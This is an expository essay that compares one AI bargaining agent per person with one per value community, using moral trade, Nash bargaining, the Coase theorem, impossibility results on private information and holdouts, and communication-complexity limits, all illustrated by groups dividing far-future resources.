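# One AI agent per person or one per community: who should bargain over shared values?

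## What are the two designs, and what would their agents bargain over?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. It can look things up, write to people and other programs, and make or accept offers. As agents get better at negotiating, people may have them bargain over moral questions, such as how much land to leave wild or how farms may treat animals, as well as commercial ones. People who care about such questions usually share their concern with others, in churches, conservation movements or looser followings of a moral outlook. A *value community* is any set of people who share some values and want a wider agreement to reflect them.

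A value community could send AI agents into a negotiation in two ways. Each member could have a *personal agent*, an AI system that bargains for and answers to only that person, and deals directly with everyone else's agent. Or the community could have one *group agent* that bargains for all its members. In mixed designs, personal agents can join or leave a *bloc*, several people who bargain with outsiders as one party. The same people with the same values may get quite different deals depending on the arrangement, and much of the theory that explains why is older than AI.

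### Trade between people who disagree about morality

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poor, eats meat, and does not think that animals matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. This is *moral trade*, in which parties with different moral views each give something up and the outcome is better by each party's own standards.

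Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something. In another of Ord's cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. These gifts would roughly cancel out, so the two donors instead give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both think well of.

Ord notes that little of this trade goes on and that few institutions support it, but his real cases include human versions of both designs. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched individual voters in different states who wanted to swap votes, so that a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Each voter bargained alone. The leader of a small single-issue party that holds the balance of power bargains for everyone who voted for the party, backing the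 government's bills in return for the policy the party cares about most.

### How two parties split the gains

Ord leaves bargaining theory to work out which of the possible deals the parties will choose. In that theory, the *surplus* is what the parties gain together by making a deal. The *disagreement point* is what each of them gets without a deal, which for Victoria and Paul is life as it was before.

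In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes completely. He set conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. They never settle for one deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are exactly alike, they gain alike. If they lose options they would not have chosen, their choice stays the same. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. Economists call this the *Nash bargaining solution*. When the parties can pay each other in money, and each extra dollar is worth about as much to them as the last, both make the same profit.

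*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the rule to a moral dispute. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the painful deaths in them. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if most wild habitat is lost. Each side scores the future from 0 (the other side decides everything) to 100 (it decides everything itself). Without a deal, the two sides race for total control, and the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. The disagreement point is therefore 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists.

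Both can do better, because their aims do not clash everywhere. The welfarists could begin with insects, which the ecologists would miss least, and leave the big animals alone. Tomasik assumes for illustration that if the welfarists reach a score of A, the ecologists can still reach 100 − A²/100. Some of the possible deals then look like this:

| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product of gains |
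|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.16 | 8 | 12.16 | 97.28 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |

The exact peak is at about 33.3 for the welfarists and 88.9 for the ecologists. If the odds of the race change to fifty-fifty and nothing else changes, the disagreement point becomes 50 for each side, and the same rule gives the welfarists 60.8 and the ecologists 63.1. The welfarists get nearly twice as much as before, though their values are the same, because they have less to fear from a breakdown. Tomasik concludes that bargains of this kind weigh people by their power, regardless of what seems fair.

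### What happens if bargaining is free

Nash's bargainers always reach a deal. Real ones often fail to, and discussions of why usually start from the Coase theorem, which goes back to the economist Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*. Economists have stated it in dozens of ways, some of them inconsistent with one another. The historian of economics Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, offers a version that holds up, and in plain words it comes to two sentences. If people are rational and bargaining costs them nothing, they will reach an efficient use of resources, whoever holds the rights at the start. If, in addition, people's valuations do not depend on how rich they are, they will reach the *same* efficient use, whoever holds the rights at the start. ("Efficient" means that no further change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.)

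Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose a third steer would do $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the steer adds $3 to the rancher's costs. Otherwise, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the steer away, and a rancher who buys it anyway gives up that $3. Either way, the rancher will want the steer only if it brings in more than its other costs plus $3.

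Coase did not think the world worked like this. Medema calls the result a useful fiction, which Coase meant as an argument against the welfare economics of his day, and notes that about two thirds of the article deals with the costs of coordination in real life. Economists call these *transaction costs*: the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them, and checking and enforcing the deal.

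If transaction costs were zero, a thousand personal agents and a pair of group agents would both reach an efficient deal, so any difference in efficiency between the designs has to come from transaction costs. Two equally efficient designs could still give a community very different shares of the gains, just as the law in the rancher's case affects how well off the farmer is but not the size of the herd.

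### Why the far future is a case of interest

Most bargains mix moral motives with ordinary wants. A neighbour who opposes a new road may love the woods or may dislike noise. Bargains about the far future mix the two much less. If people or their successors settle space, someone will have to decide how to use the resources of whole galaxies, and nearly all of those resources will be too far away to feed, house or entertain anyone involved in the decision. A person who cares what happens around a star a million light-years away will usually care for moral reasons, such as believing that the place ought to be full of happy people or that nobody ought to touch it.

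Some people's far-future wants may still be selfish. Tomasik expects some egoists to want simulations of themselves running out there, though he thinks many would be content with one immortal copy and a few backups. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, raises a more serious doubt. Very rich people may turn to whichever of their wants is slowest to be satisfied, and that want could be selfish. So "mostly moral" is only a reasonable guess about far-future bargaining.

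The gains could be very large. In Forethought's main example, most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, while a small minority of total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some deals need no division. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could jointly create beings who are blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good".

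Similar values do not guarantee easy deals. Two groups who both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since one act of worship cannot serve both gods. Forethought also doubts that two views would gain much from a compromise if each holds that twice the resources are always twice as good and has its own exact idea of how best to use them. A party can also deliberately worsen the other side's disagreement point. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives way. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources spent carrying out such threats could cancel much of the good in the future.

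Distance also affects when to bargain. Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies some 110 million light-years across. Delegates at the edge would need 55 million years to reach the centre by radio, and decisions would take just as long to get back. He concludes that it would be easiest to divide things up at the start, before anyone launches the first self-copying probes. A great deal may therefore depend on a few early agreements and on who represents whom in making them.

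### Ten people and one unit of resources

To compare the designs, suppose ten people must divide one unit of resources, perhaps the habitable land around a distant star. Six of them, the Preservers, want to keep it wild. Four of the Preservers are strict and accept no settlement on wild land, while the other two are moderates who would accept small settlements there. The other four people, the Settlers, want the land populated. Without a deal, the ten would waste the whole unit fighting over it, so everyone's disagreement point is zero.

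If each of the ten bargains separately, Nash's rule, extended to multiply ten gains instead of two, treats them all alike and gives each person control of a tenth of the land. Six tenths then stay wild and four tenths are settled. This simple outcome leaves out two complications. The moderates and the Settlers could agree on land with a few villages in it, a hybrid good that the strict Preservers would reject. And Preservers enjoy knowing that land is wild no matter who secured it, so each may be tempted to leave securing it to the others.

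**Personal agents.** In this design, ten parties bargain. The fullest proposal of this kind is Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which argues that cheap agents could remove most of the costs that now prevent bargaining. Krier heads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Krier wants everyone to have a "personal advocate" that learns its owner's preferences in detail and is loyal to the owner, within the law and the provider's terms. If a parent has a child with asthma, the parent's agent would quote a price to the agent of any diesel truck that wants to use the street, and the truck's agent would pay or choose another route. For community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, the agents would give each person an equal vote instead of bargaining over a price.

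Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, similarly describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives", each holding its owner's private information and pursuing its owner's objectives. Forethought also expects vast numbers of superintelligent delegates to search for moral trades, but leaves open whether each would serve a person or a community.

With **group agents**, only two parties bargain, one for the Preservers and one for the Settlers. Tomasik's analysis similarly treats a moral outlook such as utilitarianism as one very large trader in an economy, alongside many separate egoists. This is convenient for modeling, but it leaves aside how the members would instruct their trader.

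Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have thought much harder about what happens inside a community. *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025) describes AI systems that learn from a group's own deliberations what its members consider moral. Each system is called a *kami*, after the spirits of particular places in Shinto. The Institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents these systems as shared goods that communities create for themselves, and the project's website, Civic AI, lists neighbourhoods, schools, unions, faith groups and diasporas among the possible users. The community governs its kami, can inspect and contest what it does, and can shut it down. Taiwan offers a modest precedent. Tang reports that citizens' assemblies in Taipei and Tainan drew up different rules of conduct for AI in 2023, and describes Indigenous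 nations tuning models to their own cultures.

A kami is not quite a group agent. Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, denies that it is "the voice of a closed community". It looks after a place or a practice, with capped resources and an expiry date, and since people belong to many communities, no single kami fully represents anyone. The project's answers to critics, also on Civic AI, give the example of a temple whose kami handles translation and coordination so that the temple can take part in decisions that affect it. A group agent in the strict sense would go further and make deals on the temple's behalf. Tang and Green make a good case for community-level AI that helps members deliberate, but they don't show that members should merge their bargaining power.

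**Mixtures.** Krier gives the clearest examples. When a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, one of them may become a *holdout*, who withholds consent to win a larger payment. Krier's remedy is a voluntary "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and the software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. The owners keep their property rights throughout. Krier also imagines a factory proposing to raise its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents almost instantly forming a coalition that names one collective price for their consent. Tomasik similarly describes individual egoists banding together so that others need not negotiate with each of them.

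A mixture could take several forms among the ten. All six Preservers might bargain with the Settlers as one bloc. Or the two moderates might stay out of the bloc and offer the Settlers a few villages on wild land, leaving the four strict Preservers to bargain together or one by one. With a group agent, the moderates could argue for the villages only among their fellow Preservers, before the community's agent began bargaining. With personal agents, they can make the offer to the Settlers themselves, and the strict Preservers have to take it into account.

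## How much of the cost of bargaining do cheap agents remove?

The best argument for personal agents is that the transaction costs that prevent ordinary bargaining come mostly from the human time it takes. Consulting all 10,000 residents in Krier's factory example is impractical today, so a government sets one limit for everybody, including both a child with weak lungs and a neighbour who hardly notices the smoke.

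### The case for cheap agents

In Krier's scheme, agents would first find the people a plan affects. For example, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would need an agent to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access, and those people's agents would be easy to reach.

The agents would state their owners' wishes in far more detail than a vote or a regulation allows. An owner may accept loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or agree to share a car if it adds less than ten minutes to the journey. Krier borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it.

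Once the agents have each person's valuation of a harm, they can put a price on it. Krier's old neighbourhood in London stopped cars from driving through at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With agents, a taxi could pay a fee that changed with the traffic, and a neighbour in labour could drive to hospital for free because the other residents would want that. The agents would then settle payments automatically. They could hold money in escrow until both sides had done their part, and keep records of who breaks promises. Krier expects that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies.

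Cheap agents would let people who share a value make bargains that are now too small to bother with. Someone who cares about one species of frog could make a modest offer to each of the four hundred landowners along a river, which no conservation charity has the staff to do.

### What gets cheaper and what gets harder

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, accept much of this. They think agents may soon learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Agents can also bargain for longer than people, who want to get on with their day, because agents are limited only by computing power. An agent could open talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027 while keeping many other negotiations going.

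But Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question, because easier bargaining creates problems of its own. One is congestion. When AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers receive so many that they struggle to pick the right person, even though each applicant has acted sensibly. Employers also lose a sign of interest, since few people used to spend an evening on a letter for a job they didn't want. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to deliberately bring some costs back, for instance by charging people to post. They also expect firms to make their prices harder to compare as shoppers get better at comparing them, and they warn that one person could run many agents under false identities. That would be especially damaging where each affected person can claim compensation, because invented residents could claim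 it too.

Readers raised related doubts in comments on Krier's essay, which the Cosmos Institute published. One argued that bottlenecks appear as bargaining increases, and that suppliers often have no reason to spend computing power haggling with each customer.

Agents must also find out what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that it is much easier to represent a house seller, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than a buyer, who cares about schools, commuting, safety, style and many other things. People can't fully state such preferences, and agents may misread the ones they do state. Wishes about the far future are more like the buyer's, since few Preservers will ever have asked themselves how many villages would spoil a wild continent.

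Better agents should reduce most of these problems. They can ask more questions, write clearer contracts and filter out junk offers. They help much less when an owner wants to hide what they know. Krier gives the example of an airline that serves nuts to everyone because it can't tell a dangerous allergy from a mild one and fears getting many requests it can't check. Krier expects agents to represent each passenger's need accurately, but passengers can still exaggerate through an agent.

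### A meadow for sale

Suppose a Preserver owns a meadow and a Settler wants to build on it. Each knows what the meadow is worth to them, but knows only that its value to the other is equally likely to be any figure from $0 to $100,000. If the meadow is worth $50,000 to the Preserver and $70,000 to the Settler, any price in between would leave both better off. But the Preserver has a reason to overstate its value, and the Settler has a reason to understate it.

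The two sides could settle the price by each writing down a figure at the same moment. If the buyer's figure is higher, the sale goes through at the midpoint. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out how two sensible people would play this game. The seller asks for two thirds of the meadow's value to the seller plus $25,000, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value to the buyer plus about $8,300. Here, the Preserver asks for about $58,300 and the Settler offers $55,000, so they lose a deal that would have gained them $20,000 in total. If the meadow were worth $80,000 to the Settler, the offer would be about $61,700 and they would trade at $60,000.

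No other rules for this game would do better on average if either side can walk away and nobody outside puts in money, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. Under the best possible rules, the meadow changes hands only if it is worth at least $25,000 more to the buyer than to the seller. Seven in every sixteen worthwhile sales then fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the loss is about 16 percent of the total possible gains. More generally, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, under the same conditions, no bargaining procedure can achieve every worthwhile sale when the two sides' possible values overlap and every value in each range is possible.

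Their proof covers procedures that nobody has thought of yet, including any that AI agents may invent. If both sides play a bargaining procedure as well as they can, however many rounds it has, a coordinator could replace it by asking each side in confidence for its true value and then playing for both exactly as they would have played. The outcome would be the same, and neither side would have a reason to lie, because the coordinator already bluffs on its behalf. Economists call this the revelation principle. To find the limits of all bargaining, one therefore only has to study honest reports to a coordinator.

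If the meadow is to change hands whenever it should, the rules must give each side a reason to report honestly. That requires giving the seller the whole gain from trade, on average, and giving the buyer the same amount. The trade produces that gain only once, so an outsider would have to put in the rest. In the meadow example, this is about $16,700 per negotiation, equal to the average gain the two sides are bargaining over.

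*Bargaining with incomplete information*, a study of bargaining over time, finds that people reveal private information sooner when delay hurts them more. Agents that can haggle for months at almost no cost may therefore reveal theirs later.

The damage has limits. If everyone knows that the meadow is worth more to the Settler than to the Preserver, any price between their two ranges of values works. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the median buyer values the thing more than the median seller does. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found that two parties can trade efficiently if people want more of the good as they get richer and their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. In an ordinary market, a farmer who asks too much for wheat loses the sale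 to another farmer, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of research showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### When every person can refuse

In some deals, a party who refuses can't be replaced with someone else. Krier's property developer, for example, needs the consent of every homeowner in the street, so any one of them can hold out. The problem gets worse as the number of people who must consent grows.

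Suppose a town can create a nature reserve at a cost of $100 per resident. Half the residents are keen and value the reserve at $240 each. The other half are lukewarm and value it at $40 each. Nobody can tell which kind anyone else is, and each resident may refuse to pay. The average value is $140, so the reserve is worth creating.

If the town has only two residents, a simple rule gives keen residents a reason to tell the truth. When both say they are keen, each pays $100. When only one does, that one pays $160 and the other pays $40. When neither does, there is no reserve. A keen resident who tells the truth gains $110 on average. One who pretends to be lukewarm gains only $100 on average, because they pay just $40 if the other resident is keen but get no reserve otherwise.

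With a thousand residents, the same charges would still cover the cost if everyone were honest. But one person's answer almost never decides whether the reserve goes ahead, so any keen resident can save $120 by pretending to be lukewarm, with almost no risk of stopping the reserve. If all the keen residents do this, the town raises $40,000 of the $100,000 it needs. No other set of charges solves this, because any scheme that charges keen people noticeably more gives them a reason to pretend. Everyone must therefore pay about the same, and the lukewarm residents will refuse to pay more than $40. Even with ten residents, a voluntary scheme that created the reserve whenever it was worth the money could collect at most about $450 on average, against an average cost of about $950.

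*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers projects that need everyone's agreement, where each person's value for the project is private and independent of everyone else's. It proves that, under very mild conditions, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the number of people grows. In one example, this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile. The same problem produces holdouts when a project harms people. If a thousand homeowners must each agree to a development that harms them by different amounts, each has a reason to claim the largest harm, and the developer can't pay them all as if they were the worst affected.

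This result seriously weakens the idea that cheap bargaining is enough, because the proof already assumes that talking costs nothing. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) sets out the four conditions the result depends on: values are private and independent, people contribute voluntarily, the contributions cover the cost, and the group can't exclude anyone from the benefit. If one of these conditions fails, the project can go ahead, but usually with some drawback.

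- **Let a majority decide.** The town can charge every resident $100, and each lukewarm resident then loses $60.
- **Bring in outside money.** Someone has to make up the difference between the cost and what the least keen person would pay, multiplied by the whole population. For the thousand residents that is $60,000.
- **Shut out people who don't pay.** Dearden shows that a simple auction-like rule comes close to full efficiency in large groups if the cost is fixed however many people there are. This works for a toll road. It doesn't work for someone who is glad that a distant planet is wild, since nobody can stop them from being glad.

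Krier's own remedies for holdouts belong with the first of these. An owner who names a very high price would pay a regular tax on that price, and a coalition that blocks a project would compensate the people who lose as a result. Both remedies would discourage bluffing by making refusal expensive, so someone must have the authority to impose them on owners who never agreed. The theorem still applies to the bargaining clubs, which leave each owner free to refuse.

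Independence is the condition that value communities seem most likely to break, because members of one church or movement tend to want similar things. When values are correlated, a coordinator can check each person's answer against the others'. If almost every member of a congregation cares a great deal about its shrine, a claim not to care looks suspicious. In theory, a coordinator can sometimes use these correlations to learn everything people are hiding. Neeman (2004) showed that this depends on the strong assumption that people's beliefs about others reveal exactly what they want themselves. If two people can have the same beliefs but different preferences, some private information stays hidden.

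### Agents that can prove their instructions

Unlike a human negotiator, an AI agent may be able to prove to the others that it is following its instructions honestly, by letting a neutral program inspect them. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact about some data without showing the data.

This would stop the agent from lying, but its owner could still lie. A resident who values the reserve highly can tell an agent that the reserve is worth only $40 to them, and the agent can then prove that those are its instructions.

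The situation would be different if agents worked out their owners' preferences for themselves. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that learns a preference its owner never mentioned by noticing that the owner keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks. If agents could prove such estimates, lukewarm residents would have theirs proved in order to pay less. Anyone who declined would look keen, and the town could charge them accordingly. Very little would stay hidden, so the theorem would no longer apply.

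For this to happen, people would have to use agents that reveal their private information. Krier wants owners to have complete privacy and control over the profiles their agents keep, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices. Customers will probably prefer agents that keep their secrets. Behaviour is also poor evidence of what people want for the far future, because nobody has faced choices like one between two galaxies.

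Proof can also make holdouts more stubborn. An owner could order an agent to refuse anything less than half the surplus, and the agent could prove that it has no power to accept less. If three owners do this, no deal can satisfy them all, even if everyone's true values are public knowledge.

### Evidence from the laboratory and the oil field

Real people often bargain better than the theory predicts. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran a well-known series of experiments, reviewed in McAdams (1998), in which students bargained for money. In the basic version, a coin toss made one of two students the "controller", who chose a number from a chart that set how much each of them earned. In one chart, choosing 6 gave student A $11 and student B nothing, while choosing 1 gave A $4 and B $10. If A was the controller and considered only the chart, A would choose 6. But choosing 1 gave them $14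 in total, so B could offer A more than $7 of the $10 to choose it, and both would earn more. The pairs sat in the same room, could talk freely, and could sign a binding agreement to share the money. In this version, 23 of 24 pairs chose the number with the highest total.

Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, extended the design to groups of three, four, ten and twenty. In some groups one person controlled the choice, and in others several people controlled it jointly. Groups chose the option with the highest total payoff in 93 percent of 445 decisions, and groups of ten and twenty did so in 98 percent of theirs. Hiding the others' payoffs made little difference. Groups chose that option 94 percent of the time when participants saw everyone's payoffs and 91 percent of the time when they saw only their own.

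These results are good evidence that large groups can find efficient deals when talking is easy, but weaker evidence against Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. A single controller could choose a number without anyone else's consent, so one stubborn student couldn't block the choice. Students who saw only their own payoffs could share them with one another, and the experimenters enforced every agreement. In an earlier experiment that came closer to the theorem's conditions, groups of three students bargained with limited information, and the lower of the numbers chosen by two controllers set the payoffs. Only 9 of 15 groups reached the best outcome. McAdams notes that people bargain more efficiently face to face than anonymously, and agents that represent millions of strangers may be closer to the anonymous case.

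Field evidence is less encouraging. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*, describe research by Libecap and Wiggins on companies that drew oil from the same underground pool and would have gained from a joint plan. Groups of four or five companies could negotiate one, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups could agree on nothing. These firms had lawyers, engineers and a great deal of money at stake, so the expense of negotiating can't have been the only obstacle, and Wiggins and Libecap found that private information made contracts harder to reach. Deryugina and colleagues also cite a more hopeful theoretical result from Ellingsen and Paltseva, that bargains among many parties generally fall short of full efficiency but still leave people better off than no bargain.

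### What a group agent changes

With one agent per community, the outside party no longer needs every member's consent, so no single member can hold out. The two agents still face Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, but in the meadow example the problem eliminated only about 16 percent of the gains. In a large group where everyone can refuse, nearly all the gains can disappear.

A larger group can even make bluffing harder. The owner of the land for the nature reserve can't tell how much any one resident values it, but in a town of a thousand the average value will almost certainly be close to $140, because individual differences cancel out. The town's agent therefore has little room to bluff. This advantage shrinks if the members' feelings rise and fall together, since outsiders may then be unable to tell how strongly the group as a whole feels.

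A community's agent still has to learn what the members want, and they still have reasons to mislead it. If members who care more pay higher dues, people will understate how much they care. If the community sells its consent to a polluting factory and divides the money according to the harm each member suffers, people will overstate the harm. Flat dues mean no one can pay less by lying, but they cost each lukewarm resident $60. Even then, members may exaggerate to pull the agent's bargaining position towards their own. For example, a strict Preserver could report that one village on wild land would be as bad as fifty. A yes-or-no vote leaves less room for exaggeration, but it counts a mild preference as heavily as a passionate one. The kind of deliberation Tang and Green recommend could help members work out what they think, but it can't stop them from exaggerating.

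A group agent therefore avoids Mailath and Postlewaite's result only to the extent that members give up their right to refuse. If residents lose nothing by leaving the community and can still enjoy the reserve, those who care little about it will leave to avoid the dues, and so will those who care a lot but pretend not to. People are less likely to leave if they would lose their congregation, friends or reputation. A church may therefore be able to collect dues for a reserve when a mailing list of people with the same beliefs could not.

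## Can billions of agents work out one agreement?

Many of the obstacles discussed so far come from people hiding what they want. But even if everyone were honest, eight billion agents would still have to exchange enough information to find a good deal, and something would have to compute it. The amount of communication and computation needed depends on how the agents are connected and on what their owners want.

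### Counting messages and coalitions

| | Ten people | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Possible coalitions | 1,023 | a number with 2.4 billion digits |
| Messages if everyone writes to one hub | 10 | 8 billion |

If every agent talked to every other and each conversation took a kilobyte, the total would be 32 billion terabytes. An agent that could hold a thousand conversations a second would need about three months to talk to all the others. That is a lot of data and time, but a civilisation rich enough to settle galaxies might manage it.

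Coalitions are a much bigger problem. Any group of people might prefer a separate deal, and three hundred people can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check all the coalitions of eight billion people one by one, so a workable method has to avoid that.

A hub needs far fewer messages. If each agent sent it one kilobyte, the hub would receive eight terabytes, which fits on a large disk. The agents could also report through a tree of computers, each collecting from up to 1,000 others. Eight million computers would collect messages from the agents, 8,000 would collect from those, eight from the 8,000, and one from the eight. A message would reach the top in four steps.

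The tree saves work at the top only if each computer passes on less than it receives. This is easy when the messages can be added up, as with votes or the amount of land people would buy at a given price. It is harder when each person sends a complicated list of the trades they would accept.

### How much the agents have to tell one another

Suppose a Preserver and a Settler are dividing thirty valleys, can pay each other, and want the division with the highest total value. Each could report a value for every possible set of valleys, but there are more than a billion sets. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that, in general, no other way of exchanging information avoids this problem.

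Their proof starts from what it would take to convince an outsider that a proposed division is the best one. For every other division, the Preserver must gain no more from switching than the Settler loses. Each party knows only its own values, so the outsider needs a number in between. The Preserver confirms that they would gain no more than that number, and the Settler confirms that they would lose at least that much. The number acts as a price for the switch. With L valleys there are 2ᴸ − 1 other divisions, and each needs a price. Any conversation that reliably finds the best division must therefore also reveal these prices, even if both parties are honest.

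Two parties can always get at least half the possible value by selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder. Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing any more than half with forty items can take about 16 gigabytes of messages, which they calculated would take a typist 164 years. AI agents could send that much in minutes, so they could overcome an obstacle that would stop people. But with a hundred items, the same formula gives about 10²⁸ bytes, some 400,000 times as much as all the pairwise conversations between eight billion agents.

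These figures are for the worst case, in which a person may have an unrelated opinion about every set. A real person's wishes can probably be described much more briefly, for example as "I want the river and everything upstream of it", and an agent could send that description. The main difficulty is then computation rather than communication, because the hub must find the best division from the descriptions. Nisan and Segal note that this problem is hard in theory even when each party wants only one particular set, though software could already handle hundreds of items when they wrote.

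When the items are substitutes, a rise in the price of one valley never makes anyone want less of another. One price per valley is then enough, and Nisan and Segal describe a quick way to find the thirty prices. Krier's hope that agents can put to use the scattered knowledge Hayek described is well founded in this case. But people who share values often want things that are worth more together. Half of a migration route may be useless to the animals, so a Preserver who can't afford one half will stop wanting the other.

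Rough answers sometimes take much less communication. If each extra valley adds less value the more valleys a person already has, the agents can hand out the valleys one at a time to whoever values the next one most. This guarantees at least half the possible total, and each agent reports only one number per valley. For unrestricted preferences, *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (2024) cites a limit showing that a manageable amount of communication can guarantee only about one over the square root of the number of items as a share of the best total, or around a tenth for a hundred items.

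The far future may be one of the easier cases. If people care only about how many galaxies they get, and not which ones, agents can closely approximate the best division with very little communication. An agent could describe its owner's valuation in a hundred steps by listing how many galaxies it takes to reach each step. For ten billion galaxies, this takes less than half a kilobyte. Finding the exact best division would still take an enormous amount of communication, but few people would mind losing a fraction of a percent by using the approximation.

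All of this assumes that agents report honestly. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that if honesty must be each agent's best policy whatever the others do, even the case of substitutes can require exponentially more communication.

### Fair shares and stable shares

Once the agents know what each group could gain, they still have to divide the gains. Two of the best-known standards for this come from the theory of coalitions. A division is in the *core* if no group could do better by leaving and making its own deal. The *Shapley value* gives each person the amount they add when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

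Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied how hard it is to compute ways of dividing the gains from cooperation, such as the Shapley value, when a group's total gain is the sum of the gains and losses between each pair of its members. Suppose the strict Preservers and the moderates would gain 6 by cooperating, the moderates and the Settlers would gain 4, and the strict Preservers and the Settlers would lose 5 from being in the same deal. The Shapley value gives each party half of each gain or loss it shares with another party, so the moderates get 5, the strict Preservers get 0.5 and the Settlers lose 0.5.

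This division is easy to compute, even for billions of people, because each agent needs to know only its owner's connections. But it is unstable, because the strict Preservers and the moderates could gain 6 without the Settlers, while all three parties together gain only 5. No division of the 5 can satisfy everyone, so the core is empty.

In games of this kind, the core is empty exactly when the people could be split into two camps that would gain more in total apart than together. There are only three ways to split three parties, but each new party roughly doubles the number of splits. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that if some pairs lose by cooperating, deciding whether the core is empty is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If no pair loses, a fast method exists. Moral disagreements are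 likely to produce the hard case, since some people object to being in a deal with others at all.

Group agents have an advantage here. Thirty communities can be split into two camps in about 537 million ways, which an ordinary computer could check quickly. But the check would only show whether communities would want to leave the agreement, not whether members would want to leave their community.

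### The easy case

The Nash bargaining solution is much easier to compute, because it considers only each person's gain over the disagreement point and ignores smaller coalitions. Vazirani (2010), in *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, writes it as maximising the sum of log(vᵢ − cᵢ), where vᵢ is what person i gets from the deal and cᵢ is their disagreement point. This sum is the logarithm of Nash's product, so the same deal maximises both. If the possible outcomes form a *convex* set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible, a computer can keep improving its answer without getting stuck at a second-best one.

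When everyone's disagreement point is zero, this is the same problem that Eisenberg and Gale solved in 1959 for a market where buyers with fixed budgets divide goods. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) describes the match as exact. A search for prices can therefore find the Nash division.

Suppose the ten people from the first section have a valley and a plateau of equal size to divide, and each cares only about the land they control. Each Preserver values the valley three times as much as the plateau, and each Settler values the two equally. A hub gives everyone one token and looks for prices at which all the land sells. Those prices are 6 tokens for the whole valley and 4 for the whole plateau. Each Preserver buys a sixth of the valley, and each Settler buys a quarter of the plateau. Everyone is 25 percent better off than if each had received a tenth of both,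 and the hub had to announce only the two prices.

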